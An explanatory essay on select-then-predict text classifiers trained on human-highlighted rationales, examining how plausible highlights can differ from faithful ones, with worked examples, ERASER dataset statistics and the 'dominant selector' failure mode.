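# Plausibility and faithfulness in rationale models trained on human highlights

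## How select-then-predict models learn from human highlights

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads the whole text and marks some of its words. The second, the predictor, receives only the marked words and outputs a label, such as "negative" for a hostile film review. Researchers build classifiers this way because an ordinary neural network doesn't indicate which words mattered to its label. In a select-then-predict model, users can see exactly which words the predictor received, so researchers offer those words as a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately shows what the model's decision depended on.

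Most papers call the marked words a "rationale" or an "extractive rationale". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight", because "rationalizing" implies a human intent that the model may not have. Human annotators have also marked the words or sentences that support a label in many thousands of texts, and a selector can learn to reproduce these highlights.

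### The selector and the predictor

Let x be a text of n tokens, a token being roughly a word or a punctuation mark. In the notation of Jacovi and Goldberg, the selector m_s maps the text to a mask, m_s(x) = h. The mask is a string of n ones and zeros, with a one for every selected token. Multiplying the mask and the text position by position, written h ⊙ x, keeps the selected tokens and blanks out the others. The predictor m_p turns what remains into a label, m_p(h ⊙ x), so the model as a whole computes

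m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x).

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of datasets with human explanations, includes a one-sentence film review that illustrates the steps. Without its last two words, the review is "this film is extraordinarily horrendous and I'm not going to waste any more words", which has fourteen tokens and is labeled negative. If the selector picks the fourth and fifth tokens, the mask is 00011000000000. The predictor then receives "extraordinarily horrendous" and twelve blanks, and returns "negative". The phrase "waste any more words" also counts against the film, but it cannot have contributed to the predictor's output because the mask removed it. The selector, however, receives all fourteen tokens before it outputs the mask.

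### Training without human highlights

The architecture leaves open how the selector learns which words to pick. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both networks together on labelled texts in which nobody had marked any words. For a text with label y and a mask h, their cost is

‖m_p(h ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁‖h‖ + λ₂ Σ_t |h_t − h_(t−1)|.

The first term is the squared error of the prediction (the labels were star ratings, rescaled to 0–1). The second counts the selected tokens and the third counts the places where the mask switches between zero and one, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. In the film review, selecting "extraordinarily horrendous" gives two switches, while selecting "horrendous" and "waste" gives four. Both selections have two tokens, so the third term penalises scattered words more than phrases.

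Ordinary gradient training doesn't work for the selector because a mask of ones and zeros has no derivative. Lei and colleagues instead let the selector output a probability p(h | x) for each mask, sample a few masks, and average the loss times the derivative of log p(h | x). This average estimates the gradient, which they use to shift probability towards masks with a low loss. They tested the method on beer reviews by comparing the selected words with annotators' tags for the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the selected words fell inside the right sentences, against 80.6 per cent for a baseline that picked words by attention weight (the weight a network gives each token when it combines them).

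Later users found this kind of training hard to control. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, report that results swing with the random seed and with the settings for length and continuity, and that the selector tends to degenerate until it picks the whole text or none of it. Their alternative, FRESH, cuts the training connection between the two networks and proceeds in three stages:

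1. A "support model" learns to classify full texts in the ordinary way. Its attention weights or gradients then supply an importance score for every token.
2. A simple rule turns the scores into a mask of pseudo-labels. The rule takes either the k highest-scoring tokens or the contiguous span of k tokens with the highest total. This mask can serve as the highlight directly, or a separate selector can learn to predict it.
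3. A new predictor trains from scratch on the selected words alone.

The importance scores serve only to propose words, and they need not describe the support model correctly because that model takes no part in the final prediction. On film reviews cut to 30 per cent of their length, the best FRESH variants reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read the full reviews. The better of two versions of the 2016 method averaged 0.87 in the same comparison, with a range of 0.80 to 0.91 over five random seeds.

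### Training on human highlights

Highlight supervision replaces the pseudo-labels, or supplements them, with marks that people made. Write g for the human mask and p_t for the probability with which the selector picks token t. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the two, summed over tokens:

L_highlight = −Σ_t ( g_t log p_t + (1 − g_t) log(1 − p_t) ).

Suppose an annotator marked only "extraordinarily horrendous" in the film review. A selector that gives "horrendous" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that token. If it also gives "waste" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 2.30, although "waste" is good evidence for the label. The loss measures agreement with the annotator, regardless of whether an unmarked word would have helped the predictor.

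Training regimes differ in what the selector learns from besides the highlight loss. In a pipeline, it learns only from that loss. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built such pipelines as baselines for a benchmark. They first trained a selector to classify each sentence as part of the human highlight or not (or each token, for datasets with very short texts). They then trained a predictor, which shares no parameters with the selector, on the human highlights. The predictor receives the selector's choices only at test time, so the selector never learns from the predictor's errors.

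In joint training the two networks learn together on a sum of losses,

L_joint = L_class + L_highlight + Ω,

where L_class is the classification loss and Ω stands for the penalties on length and on switches. DeYoung and colleagues trained a version of the 2016 model like this. The selector now receives two gradients. One pulls it towards the human marks and the other towards whatever words lower the predictor's error, while the predictor adapts to whatever words arrive. The difference matters a good deal for what a selector can learn. A pipeline selector has no incentive to favour a pattern that helps the predictor unless the pattern is already present in the human marks. A jointly trained selector can also acquire patterns that no annotator ever followed, provided the predictor comes to exploit them.

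Some systems fit neither description exactly. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) uses one network to both select and predict, which is the extreme case of joint training. The network classifies each sentence of a document separately, and the sentence with the most confident classification supplies both the highlight and the label. When human highlights are available, training adds a cross-entropy loss on the sentence scores. FRESH can mix human highlights into the pseudo-labels used to train its selector. The selector is still never trained on the predictor's loss, although the pseudo-labels come from a support model trained on the class labels.

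### Where the human highlights come from

Much of this work uses the seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues collected in the ERASER benchmark and converted to a common format. Most of the highlights already existed, but the team added annotations for some of the test sets. They also measured agreement between annotators, mainly with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

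| Dataset | What the label states | Average tokens per text | Share of text marked, training set | Cohen's κ | Texts used for κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a trial report finds that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% | none | none |
| BoolQ | yes or no, to a question about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.618 | 199 |
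| Movie Reviews | positive or negative review | 774 | 9.4% | 0.712 | 96 |
| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.854 | 24 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 17.4% | 0.728 | 99 |
| CoS-E | the right answer to a multiple-choice commonsense question | 28 | 26.6% | 0.619 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 16 | 27.3% | 0.743 | 9,807 |

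DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better throughout, which is fair by the usual reading of κ, but the figures call for some caution. The highest is based on 24 documents. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own marks, which inflates the agreement. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the benchmark team made the second set of marks. Evidence Inference has no figure because a single medical professional made the new annotations for each document.

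In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to mark the most important words and phrases in film reviews that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, and told them they need not mark everything. Four people who followed such instructions marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. The annotator who marked the most overlapped with 80 per cent of the phrases chosen by the one who marked the fewest. The one who marked the fewest overlapped with only 40 per cent of the other's phrases, even though any overlap counted as a match.

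Annotators often left evidence unmarked in these reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues commissioned exhaustive marking for 50 of the validation reviews, annotators marked 19.1 per cent of the text, compared with 7.5 per cent in the original validation set. A selector trained on the original marks is therefore penalised for picking much of the evidence they missed. The marks in MultiRC had a different purpose. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the dataset's creators collected them to check that each question required several sentences to answer.

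Annotators also tend to know the label before they mark anything. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe such datasets as containing human justifications "for the true label". In the 2007 film-review study, one of the three authors marked 1,800 reviews to support labels they already had. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that e-SNLI annotators received both sentences and the label, then highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, under rules that differed by label.

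The label can change what a phrase seems to support. In a separate trial, Zaidan and colleagues had annotators choose the label as well as the phrases. One annotator marked part of a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive verdict, and another marked some of the same words as evidence for a negative one. A selector trained on human highlights must reproduce choices that people mostly made knowing the label, but its only input is the text.

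### Why people supervise selectors

The earliest argument for collecting highlights was that they would improve accuracy. A review has hundreds of words but only one label, so a learning algorithm needs many examples to work out which words account for the label. Zaidan and colleagues called highlights a shortcut through this "credit assignment" problem. They deleted a marked phrase from a training review and required the classifier to be less confident about the cut version than about the original. Accuracy on 200 test reviews rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. Their classifier was a support vector machine, a linear model that read the whole review, so select-then-predict models may not see the same gain. When Jain and colleagues added human highlights to the 2016 method and to FRESH, classification on Evidence Inference improved considerably for the 2016 method and slightly for FRESH. Neither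 improved on MultiRC.

Stability is probably the stronger practical reason to train on human highlights. For the single-sentence model of Glockner and colleagues on MultiRC, doing so cut the standard deviation of highlight F1 over three random seeds from 15.1 to 0.6 and raised the average from 21.4 to 46.1 out of 100. Supervised highlights also appeal more to readers, a quality called plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Strout, Zhang and Mooney in which people preferred the highlights of a model trained on human ones. The dataset paper *e-SNLI* (2018) also suggested that its highlighted words could be used to supervise explanation models.

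Marking trial reports for ERASER took medical professionals 31 minutes and cost about 13 dollars per document. Glockner and colleagues also consider highlights from unsupervised models more trustworthy as explanations than those from models trained on human highlights, because an unsupervised model selects words solely for their use in the task, without interference from a second objective.

If a selector has learned to copy the words that people marked, does its highlight still show what the model's decision depended on, or is it only more convincing? And can the selector's choice of words encode the label for the predictor, regardless of what those words mean?

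## Why a convincing highlight need not be a faithful one

A highlight can seem reasonable to readers without showing how the model reached its label, though researchers have often conflated the two qualities. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

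A highlight is therefore plausible to a reader but faithful to a model. The phrase "true reasoning process" is loose, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues use a narrower definition for highlights, calling one faithful if it corresponds to the inputs that the model relied on most. Matching the words that people marked counts only towards plausibility, because it doesn't establish that the model relied on those words.

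The usual measure of agreement is token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the selected tokens. Suppose an annotator marked "extraordinarily horrendous" in the film review from the previous section and a selector picks "film is extraordinarily horrendous". Two of the four selected tokens are in the human highlight (precision 0.5) and the selector found both marked tokens (recall 1), so token F1 is 0.67. Human annotators don't reach 1 either, averaging between 0.62 on BoolQ and 0.87 on FEVER in ERASER's agreement figures. Token F1 depends only on the annotator's and selector's masks, so it would stay the same if a developer replaced the predictor with one that gave the opposite label to every text.

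Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any highlight simplifies the computation it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to misdescribe the model on some inputs. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task, model or kind of text. Researchers still have no agreed way to answer that question. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

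### The argument that the two are separate

The argument has three premises:

1. People mark highlights without reference to any model.
2. Two models can give a text the same label while depending on different words in it.
3. A highlight is faithful to a model only to the extent that it shows the words that model depended on.

It follows that a single human highlight cannot be fully faithful to both models.

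The first premise is hard to dispute for the datasets in use. Annotators had the text and usually the label, and the film-review highlights date from 2007, years before the neural selectors now trained on them. The highlights may not even show what led a person to choose the label. Dataset builders assume that annotators agree with the labels they explain, but Wiegreffe and Marasović cite studies that found disagreement in several tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

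Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, raises a similar doubt about language models that give reasons for people's choices. Wang writes that "plausibility is not source tracking," meaning that a reason can be coherent and psychologically well informed without identifying what produced the choice. Wang cites an experiment in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. Wang also separates faithfulness to the language model's own computation from accuracy about the human decision, since a stated reason could have either without the other. Similarly, even if an annotator's highlights showed exactly why the annotator called a review negative, they would not show why a classifier did.

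The second premise needs more support. Two classifiers could both label the film review "negative", one relying on "horrendous" and the other on "waste". Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a text in which "great" occurs twice and the annotator marks one occurrence. The mark is a valid justification of the label, but the model may have used the other "great". They also cite Carton and colleagues, who found that human highlights are not always sufficient for the predictions of highly accurate models and do not always include all the evidence for them. An accurate model can therefore depend on words that people left unmarked.

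Some existing tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which contradicts the second premise. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption. They state it to make it explicit, and leave the debate about its merits to others. If it is true, a method that explains two models with the same predictions differently must be unfaithful. The assumption seems most defensible for two models that agree on every possible input, which nobody can check for texts of any length. The separateness argument requires only that two models agree on one text. The "horrendous" and "waste" classifiers agree on this review but would disagree about a review that contained only one of the two words.

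The human highlight cannot be fully faithful to both models, though it could still be partly faithful to each. A high token F1 therefore does not prove faithfulness. Plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict, however, because a model may depend on exactly the words people marked. Training on those marks may make this more likely by changing what the model depends on.

Human judgement can't establish whether a highlight is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that anyone able to say which words a model depended on would already understand the model and would need no explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a training set of faithful highlights, so human highlights can only teach a selector to be plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human ratings kept out of faithfulness tests, but researchers still use them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech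 detection, asks annotators to score a highlight's faithfulness from 1 to 5, given the text, the highlighted words and the predicted label. The top score is for highlights that "fully capture the model's decision basis". With only those materials, an annotator can judge only whether the words seem to support the label, which is a judgement of plausibility.

Measuring how well people perform with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with sensible-looking words, and their decisions would improve. The highlights would still misdescribe the model, because they were chosen at random.

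### The four combinations

Two toy classifiers can illustrate every combination of plausibility and faithfulness, because we know exactly what each decision depends on. Classifier A returns "negative" for any review that contains "horrendous", and "positive" otherwise. Classifier B returns "negative" for any review that contains "film", and "positive" otherwise, a rule it might have learned from a lopsided training set. Both return "negative" for "this film is extraordinarily horrendous and I'm not going to waste any more words". A separate program then supplies the highlight.

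| Classifier | Highlight | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "horrendous" | yes | yes |
| A | "waste any more words" | yes | no |
| B | "film" | no | yes |
| B | "going to" | no | no |

The highlight "film" may be the most useful of the four to a developer because it exposes a classifier that needs repair, yet its token F1 against the human marks is zero. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes this as a pitfall of scoring explanations against human knowledge. Human knowledge is independent of the model, so a faithful explanation of a model that works strangely gets an unfairly low score. The flaw is easy to miss when the models being tested happen to work as people expect.

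The highlight "waste any more words" does the most harm because a reader has no reason to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since its faithfulness has legal consequences. According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), poorly designed explanations could also spread false knowledge among users. A doctor, for instance, might form false beliefs about the disease as well as the software.

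It is easy to produce explanations that are convincing but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, writes an explanation of the model's decision. Nothing in that design guarantees that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. A select-then-predict model bases its prediction only on the words it selects, but the selector's reasons for choosing them remain hidden.

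### When the prediction is wrong

Human highlights support the correct label. A selector that has learned to copy them may therefore pick out evidence for that label even when the model predicts a different one.

Suppose an annotator marks "never regret" in the invented positive review "You will never regret seeing this film", and a well-trained selector picks the same two words. The predictor then labels the review negative, because "never" and "regret" appeared mostly in negative reviews in its training data. Token F1 is a perfect 1 because the selection matches the annotation, but "never regret" is a poor reason for calling a review negative.

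Plausibility can mean two things in this example. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg define it as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Overlap with human marks measures support for the correct label, and "never regret" is plausible only in this second sense. The two usually coincide when the model is right but can differ when it is wrong, so a token F1 averaged over a whole test set mixes them.

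How faithful the highlight is depends on the architecture. In the select-then-predict model, the predictor received only "never regret", so a developer can see that the selector found the right words and the predictor misread them. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as one use of highlights. Suppose instead that an ordinary classifier reads the full review and a separate selector, trained on human marks, supplies the highlight. If the classifier returned "negative" because of the word "film", the highlight "never regret" conceals the cause of the error. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation method must work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. They therefore advise against using correct labels in faithfulness tests, because those labels bring in people's views of what the model should have done.

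A mistake is harder to catch when the highlight makes it look reasonable than when the highlight clashes with the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's other paper gives a fictional example of a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model whose selector learned from human highlights wrongly labels this review negative and highlights "disappointed". The model has learned a strong association between "Iran" and negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. Annotators tend not to mark a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the selector has learned not to highlight it. A reader would conclude that the model made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed", when it had labelled the review negative because it mentioned Iran.

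Most evidence about how readers react comes from explanations that language models write in sentences, so it applies to highlights only by analogy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was wrong. It warns that this may make users worse at spotting errors. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, trace the problem to a habit from ordinary conversation, where a plausible explanation usually goes with a correct decision. Optimising a system for plausibility regardless of whether its decisions are right breaks that link, so people trust it too much or too little.

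*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) examined models that learn a task from a handful of examples, and found a strong correlation between classification accuracy and agreement with human highlights. If this correlation also holds across individual texts, an odd highlight is a useful hint that the label may be wrong. Training on human highlights would weaken that hint, because it teaches the selector to choose sensible-looking highlights for every text, including those that the predictor will get wrong.

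### Plausibility as an incentive

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. Drawing on social science research, they list several reasons people explain things, such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, and justifying a decision to others. Only justification requires persuading the listener, and it serves the person explaining. Someone reads a model's highlight to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it, even when it is correct. Building a model to be plausible therefore serves a different goal from the user's. When such a model is wrong, they compare the result to an intentional lie rather than an innocent mistake, and they conclude that "modeling and pursuing plausibility in AI explanations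 is an ethical issue".

The language of lying fits poorly with their objection that the word "rationale" implies human intent. They would answer that readers attribute intentions to models anyway, so a misleading highlight affects readers much as a lie would. The incentive does not require intent, because it is whatever the training loss rewards, and developers choose the loss.

Jacovi and Goldberg's worry that a highlight may justify the model's decision without showing how the model reached it applies more to joint training than to a pipeline. The highlight loss doesn't depend on the label the model predicts. In a pipeline, training rewards the selector for marking evidence of the correct label, whatever the predictor then outputs. The highlight therefore supports the model's decision only when that decision is correct, and in the "never regret" case it is evidence against the decision.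 In joint training, the selector does best by marking words that lead the predictor to a label and that people would also accept as a reason for it, even if something else led the selector to that label.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a similar incentive in the training of language models. Developers train these models on people's ratings of their responses, and raters reward text that seems coherent. The paper calls this training "effectively equivalent to optimizing for plausibility".

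An obvious reply is that an explanation nobody can follow is useless, however faithful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users could not understand technical explanations, even correct ones, and never said they wanted to know how the algorithm worked. It suggests that users may benefit from explanations that favour plausibility in context over exhaustive algorithmic detail. But one expert it quotes warned that in critical medical uses a false explanation may be "more fatal".

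In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) answer Jacovi and Goldberg by arguing that plausibility makes explanations easier to understand. They quote Zhou and colleagues (2022), who say that a method closer to human reasoning may be preferable "given the same level of correctness". Under that condition, plausibility is a reason to choose between equally faithful explanations, but not to accept a less faithful one. Resck and colleagues add that they train only the classifier on human marks, never the method that explains it. A select-then-predict model can't use this defence unchanged, because its selector is part of the classifier and also produces the explanation.

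Jacovi and Goldberg answer that following an explanation differs from being persuaded by it. A reader who can follow the steps a model took can then judge whether those steps were sensible. The highlight "film" for classifier B lets anyone see that the classifier called the review negative because of that word, and that it shouldn't have. A reader who saw "waste any more words" for classifier A would be persuaded but would have understood nothing about the classifier.

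I expect the distinction to be harder to maintain in training than in theory. A highlight is easy to follow partly because of its form. Penalties on length and on switches can encourage short, continuous highlights without any human marks. But annotators also show a selector which units make sense to people, for example that "never regret" belongs together and that "regret" alone would mislead. A selector trained on their marks learns this along with their opinion of which evidence matters, because the highlight loss can't separate the two.

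## What "faithful by construction" guarantees and what it leaves open

Jain and colleagues call the highlights of a select-then-predict model "faithful by construction" because their faithfulness follows from the architecture and doesn't have to be tested. This guarantee holds for the predictor but doesn't cover what happens in the selector.

### What the architecture rules out

Take the formula m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x) and hold the mask h fixed. Two texts x and x′ that share the selected tokens then give the predictor the same input:

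if h ⊙ x = h ⊙ x′, then m_p(h ⊙ x) = m_p(h ⊙ x′).

Suppose the selector picks only "extraordinarily horrendous" from the film review that ends "not going to waste any more words". If the ending were changed to "not going to watch any better films" and the selector still returned the same mask, the label would stay the same.

The architecture guarantees only that unselected words cannot reach the predictor directly. They can still affect the prediction indirectly, because the selector reads them before it chooses. Changing an unselected word can change the mask, and the new mask can change the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls the property "certification of exclusion" and describes it as a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction, which is too strong if taken literally.

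Even this guarantee requires careful implementation. Jain and colleagues point out that in networks such as BERT, a widely used language model, the representation of a word may contain information from any other word in the text. If the selector passed its representations to the predictor, they could carry information from unselected words. The FRESH predictor avoids this by encoding the selected text from scratch.

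The guarantee also doesn't cover which parts of the highlighted text the model used. Glockner and colleagues, whose model selects whole sentences, note that readers can't tell from a highlight whether the model used everything in the sentence.

The argument holds however the selector learned to choose words, even if it ignored the label. Liu and colleagues trained such a selector, which learned only to pick about a tenth of the words in each beer review. Its snippets were all faithful by construction. A predictor trained on them reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training reviews but generalised poorly. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same snippets, so they contained little sentiment.

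### The best case for training on human highlights

Highlight supervision changes the selector's parameters but not the model's architecture, so the faithfulness guarantee still holds, whether the selector and predictor are trained in a pipeline or jointly. A defender of supervision can also claim that training a select-then-predict model on human highlights changes the predictor's input, whereas training a separate highlighting program on them changes only the description of the decision.

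A predictor might call a review negative whenever it receives the word "film". If training on human marks teaches the selector to send it "horrendous" and leave out "film", the predictor can no longer use its bad rule and has to learn a better one. On this view, human marks correct the model, and its highlights look more sensible because its decisions have become more sensible.

Some of Glockner and colleagues' results fit this account. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a text supports a claim, supervision hardly changed accuracy (90.1 per cent without it, 90.7 with it), but the share of cases in which the model found the right label and selected a complete human highlight rose from 72.2 to 83.9 per cent. The model predicts the label from the selected sentence and the claim, so supervision changed which sentences it actually used.

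FEVER has a known shortcut: certain phrases in the claim give away the answer without the evidence. On a version of the test set built to defeat this shortcut, the models averaged an F1 of 67.8 with supervision and 65.1 without it. The 2.7-point gain is encouraging but smaller than the supervised score's standard deviation of 3.7, and both scores are far below the roughly 90 that the models reached on the ordinary test set.

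In MultiRC, where the model judges proposed answers to a question, supervision can change which sentences the model selects without much changing why it rejects an answer. Among false answers that the model correctly rejected, people had marked 36.2 per cent of the selected sentences without supervision and 80.3 per cent with it. But when Glockner and colleagues deleted all the human-marked sentences from the documents, an ordinary BERT classifier still identified 81.8 per cent of the false answers. The classifier seems to have rejected an answer whenever it found no support for it. A supervised model may do the same while highlighting the sentence that a person would have cited.

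If supervision improved what the predictor relies on, supervised models should also be less affected by irrelevant text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding distracting sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. A good selector leaves the added sentence out, so it never reaches the predictor. Under the strongest attack, select-then-predict models in many cases lost less than 10 per cent of their performance, compared with 11 to 27 per cent for models that use the full text. However, models trained on human highlights lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than those trained without them, possibly because the added sentences resembled evidence. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the attack added "Jason Bourne was unmarried", the sort of sentence that a selector trained on human highlights has learned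 to select.

In this architecture, training on human highlights affects the model's decision as well as the explanation shown for it. So far, the evidence on whether it gives the predictor better reasons differs by task.

### The dominant selector

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why the selector chose particular words. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the risk with the fictional film review from the previous section, where a selector trained on human highlights marks "disappointed" although the negative label depends on "Iran".

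They call this failure a dominant selector. The selector in effect settles the label from one span of text, A, and then passes on a different span, B, that will lead the predictor to the same label. Here A is "Iran" and B is "disappointed". It may seem puzzling that B can do this job, since plenty of favourable reviews contain "disappointed" too ("not disappointed", for example). Some invented counts show how it works. Suppose that 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed":

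| Reviews containing "disappointed" (invented counts) | Negative | Positive | Total | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| also contain "Iran" | 450 | 50 | 500 | 0.9 |
| do not contain "Iran" | 150 | 350 | 500 | 0.3 |
| all | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.6 |

If the selector passes on "disappointed" from all 1,000 reviews, the predictor learns that 60 per cent of reviews with that word are negative. If the selector instead passes it on only when the review also contains "Iran", the predictor receives it from 500 reviews, of which 450 are negative. The predictive value of "disappointed" then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the same as that of "Iran", even though the predictor never receives the word "Iran".

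Suppose also that every review contains "interesting", and that the selector passes this word to the predictor for the other 500 reviews. The predictor learns to answer "positive" when it receives "interesting", which is correct for 350 of them. The full model gets 800 of the 1,000 reviews right, the same as a classifier that openly used the presence of "Iran". A classifier that labelled every review containing "disappointed" negative would have got 600 right.

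Liu and colleagues express the general point in conditional probabilities. Let Y be the label, Z the selected words and g the selector. The predictor learns P(Y | Z, g), the relation between words and labels among the examples that g passes to it. Earlier work assumed that it learns P(Y | Z), the relation in the original data. In the invented counts, P(Y | Z) is 0.6 and P(Y | Z, g) is 0.9. Liu and colleagues show that selection can make even a pattern unrelated to the label in the original data predictive, and that joint training may then strengthen the effect.

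The dominant selector does not violate the guarantee. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" makes the selector switch from "disappointed" to "interesting", which flips the label. A developer who tested the predictor alone would find that it responds to those two words much as a person might, and would have no reason to suspect that a country's name affected the label.

### Copying marks that people made with the label in hand

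Training on human highlights teaches the selector to leave "Iran" out of the rationale. It also pushes the selector towards determining the label before it selects words, because annotators usually knew the label when they chose which words to highlight.

Suppose, using the invented counts again, that annotators marked "disappointed" in all 600 negative reviews and in none of the 400 positive ones. The selector has to predict those marks from the text. If it ignores "Iran", its best option is to give "disappointed" a probability of 0.6 in every review, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.67 on that token. If it gives the word a probability of 0.9 in reviews that contain "Iran" and 0.3 in the others, the loss falls to 0.47. With a cut-off at 0.5, it then selects "disappointed" in exactly the 500 reviews that contain "Iran".

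This is the same dominant selector as before, but this time it was trained without a predictor. A pipeline does not prevent the problem, because the human highlights already depend on the label. A predictor trained on those highlights would also have learned that "disappointed" always means "negative", since people highlighted it only in negative reviews.

Real annotators are less consistent than this, but their instructions encouraged the same approach. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to "justify why a review is positive or negative" and to give "convincing support for the class of interest". They also observed that most of the reviews mix praise, criticism and factual description, and that a mostly critical review can still recommend the film. Glockner and colleagues quote a negative review in which four consecutive sentences praise the actors, the scenes and a subplot, and the fifth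 begins "but the film ultimately fails". The human highlight includes only a phrase from the fifth. To match it, a selector has to leave out "i also liked the subplot" because the overall verdict is negative, although an annotator might well have marked the same words in a favourable review.

Inferring the verdict first is harmless when the inference rests on the words that the selector then picks. For example, "ultimately fails" reveals the verdict and would also be a fair highlight. Inferring first is a problem when it relies on a clue elsewhere in the text that the selector leaves out.

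The pressure should therefore vary between datasets. It is probably strong for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the rules for marking words differed by label. It should be weaker for FEVER. According to Glockner and colleagues, a FEVER document contains evidence for or against a claim, but not both, so a selector can find the relevant sentence without judging the claim. In MultiRC, the same marked sentences apply to every proposed answer to a question, true or false, so knowing the label would not help a selector find them.

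The single-sentence model of Glockner and colleagues gives some idea of how far a selector can get without reading the whole document. It scores each sentence separately, so a clue in one sentence cannot change the label that another yields. With supervision, 86.9 per cent of the sentences it chose from film reviews were ones people had marked, so a sentence's own wording is often enough to find one good candidate. Finding everything people marked in a review is harder and may require knowing the review's overall verdict.

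The restriction reduces accuracy. Without human highlights, the model labelled 60.6 per cent of the film reviews correctly, against 90.1 per cent for a BERT classifier that read them in full. It had been trained to link the overall label to single sentences, many of which suggested the opposite label. Training on human highlights taught it which sentences to use and raised its accuracy to 85.8 per cent.

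### Summary or evidence

The meaning of a highlight depends on when the model chose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg say people might read a highlight either as a summary of the text for a decision the model has yet to make, or as evidence for one it has already made.

| | Highlight as summary | Highlight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When the choice of words happens | before the decision | after the decision |
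| Whether the choice depends on the label | no | yes |
| What the words contain | all the information behind the decision | support for the decision |
| Whether the words are enough for the decision | yes | yes |

Whether a user reads the highlight as a summary or as evidence affects what they may conclude from the words it leaves out. A user who took "the film ultimately fails" as a summary of the extract above would conclude that the reviewer found nothing to praise, but if the phrase is read as evidence for the negative label, the user can't infer anything from it about the rest of the review.

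Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a long customer review that calls a book holder nice and sturdy but a little too expensive. Two fictional models label the review positive. The first highlights "nice", and the second highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. If a customer wants to know whether sturdiness affected the label, the second model's highlight seems to offer an answer, but the first model's does not, because its selector may have weighed the whole review and then picked a word that trivially agrees with the label.

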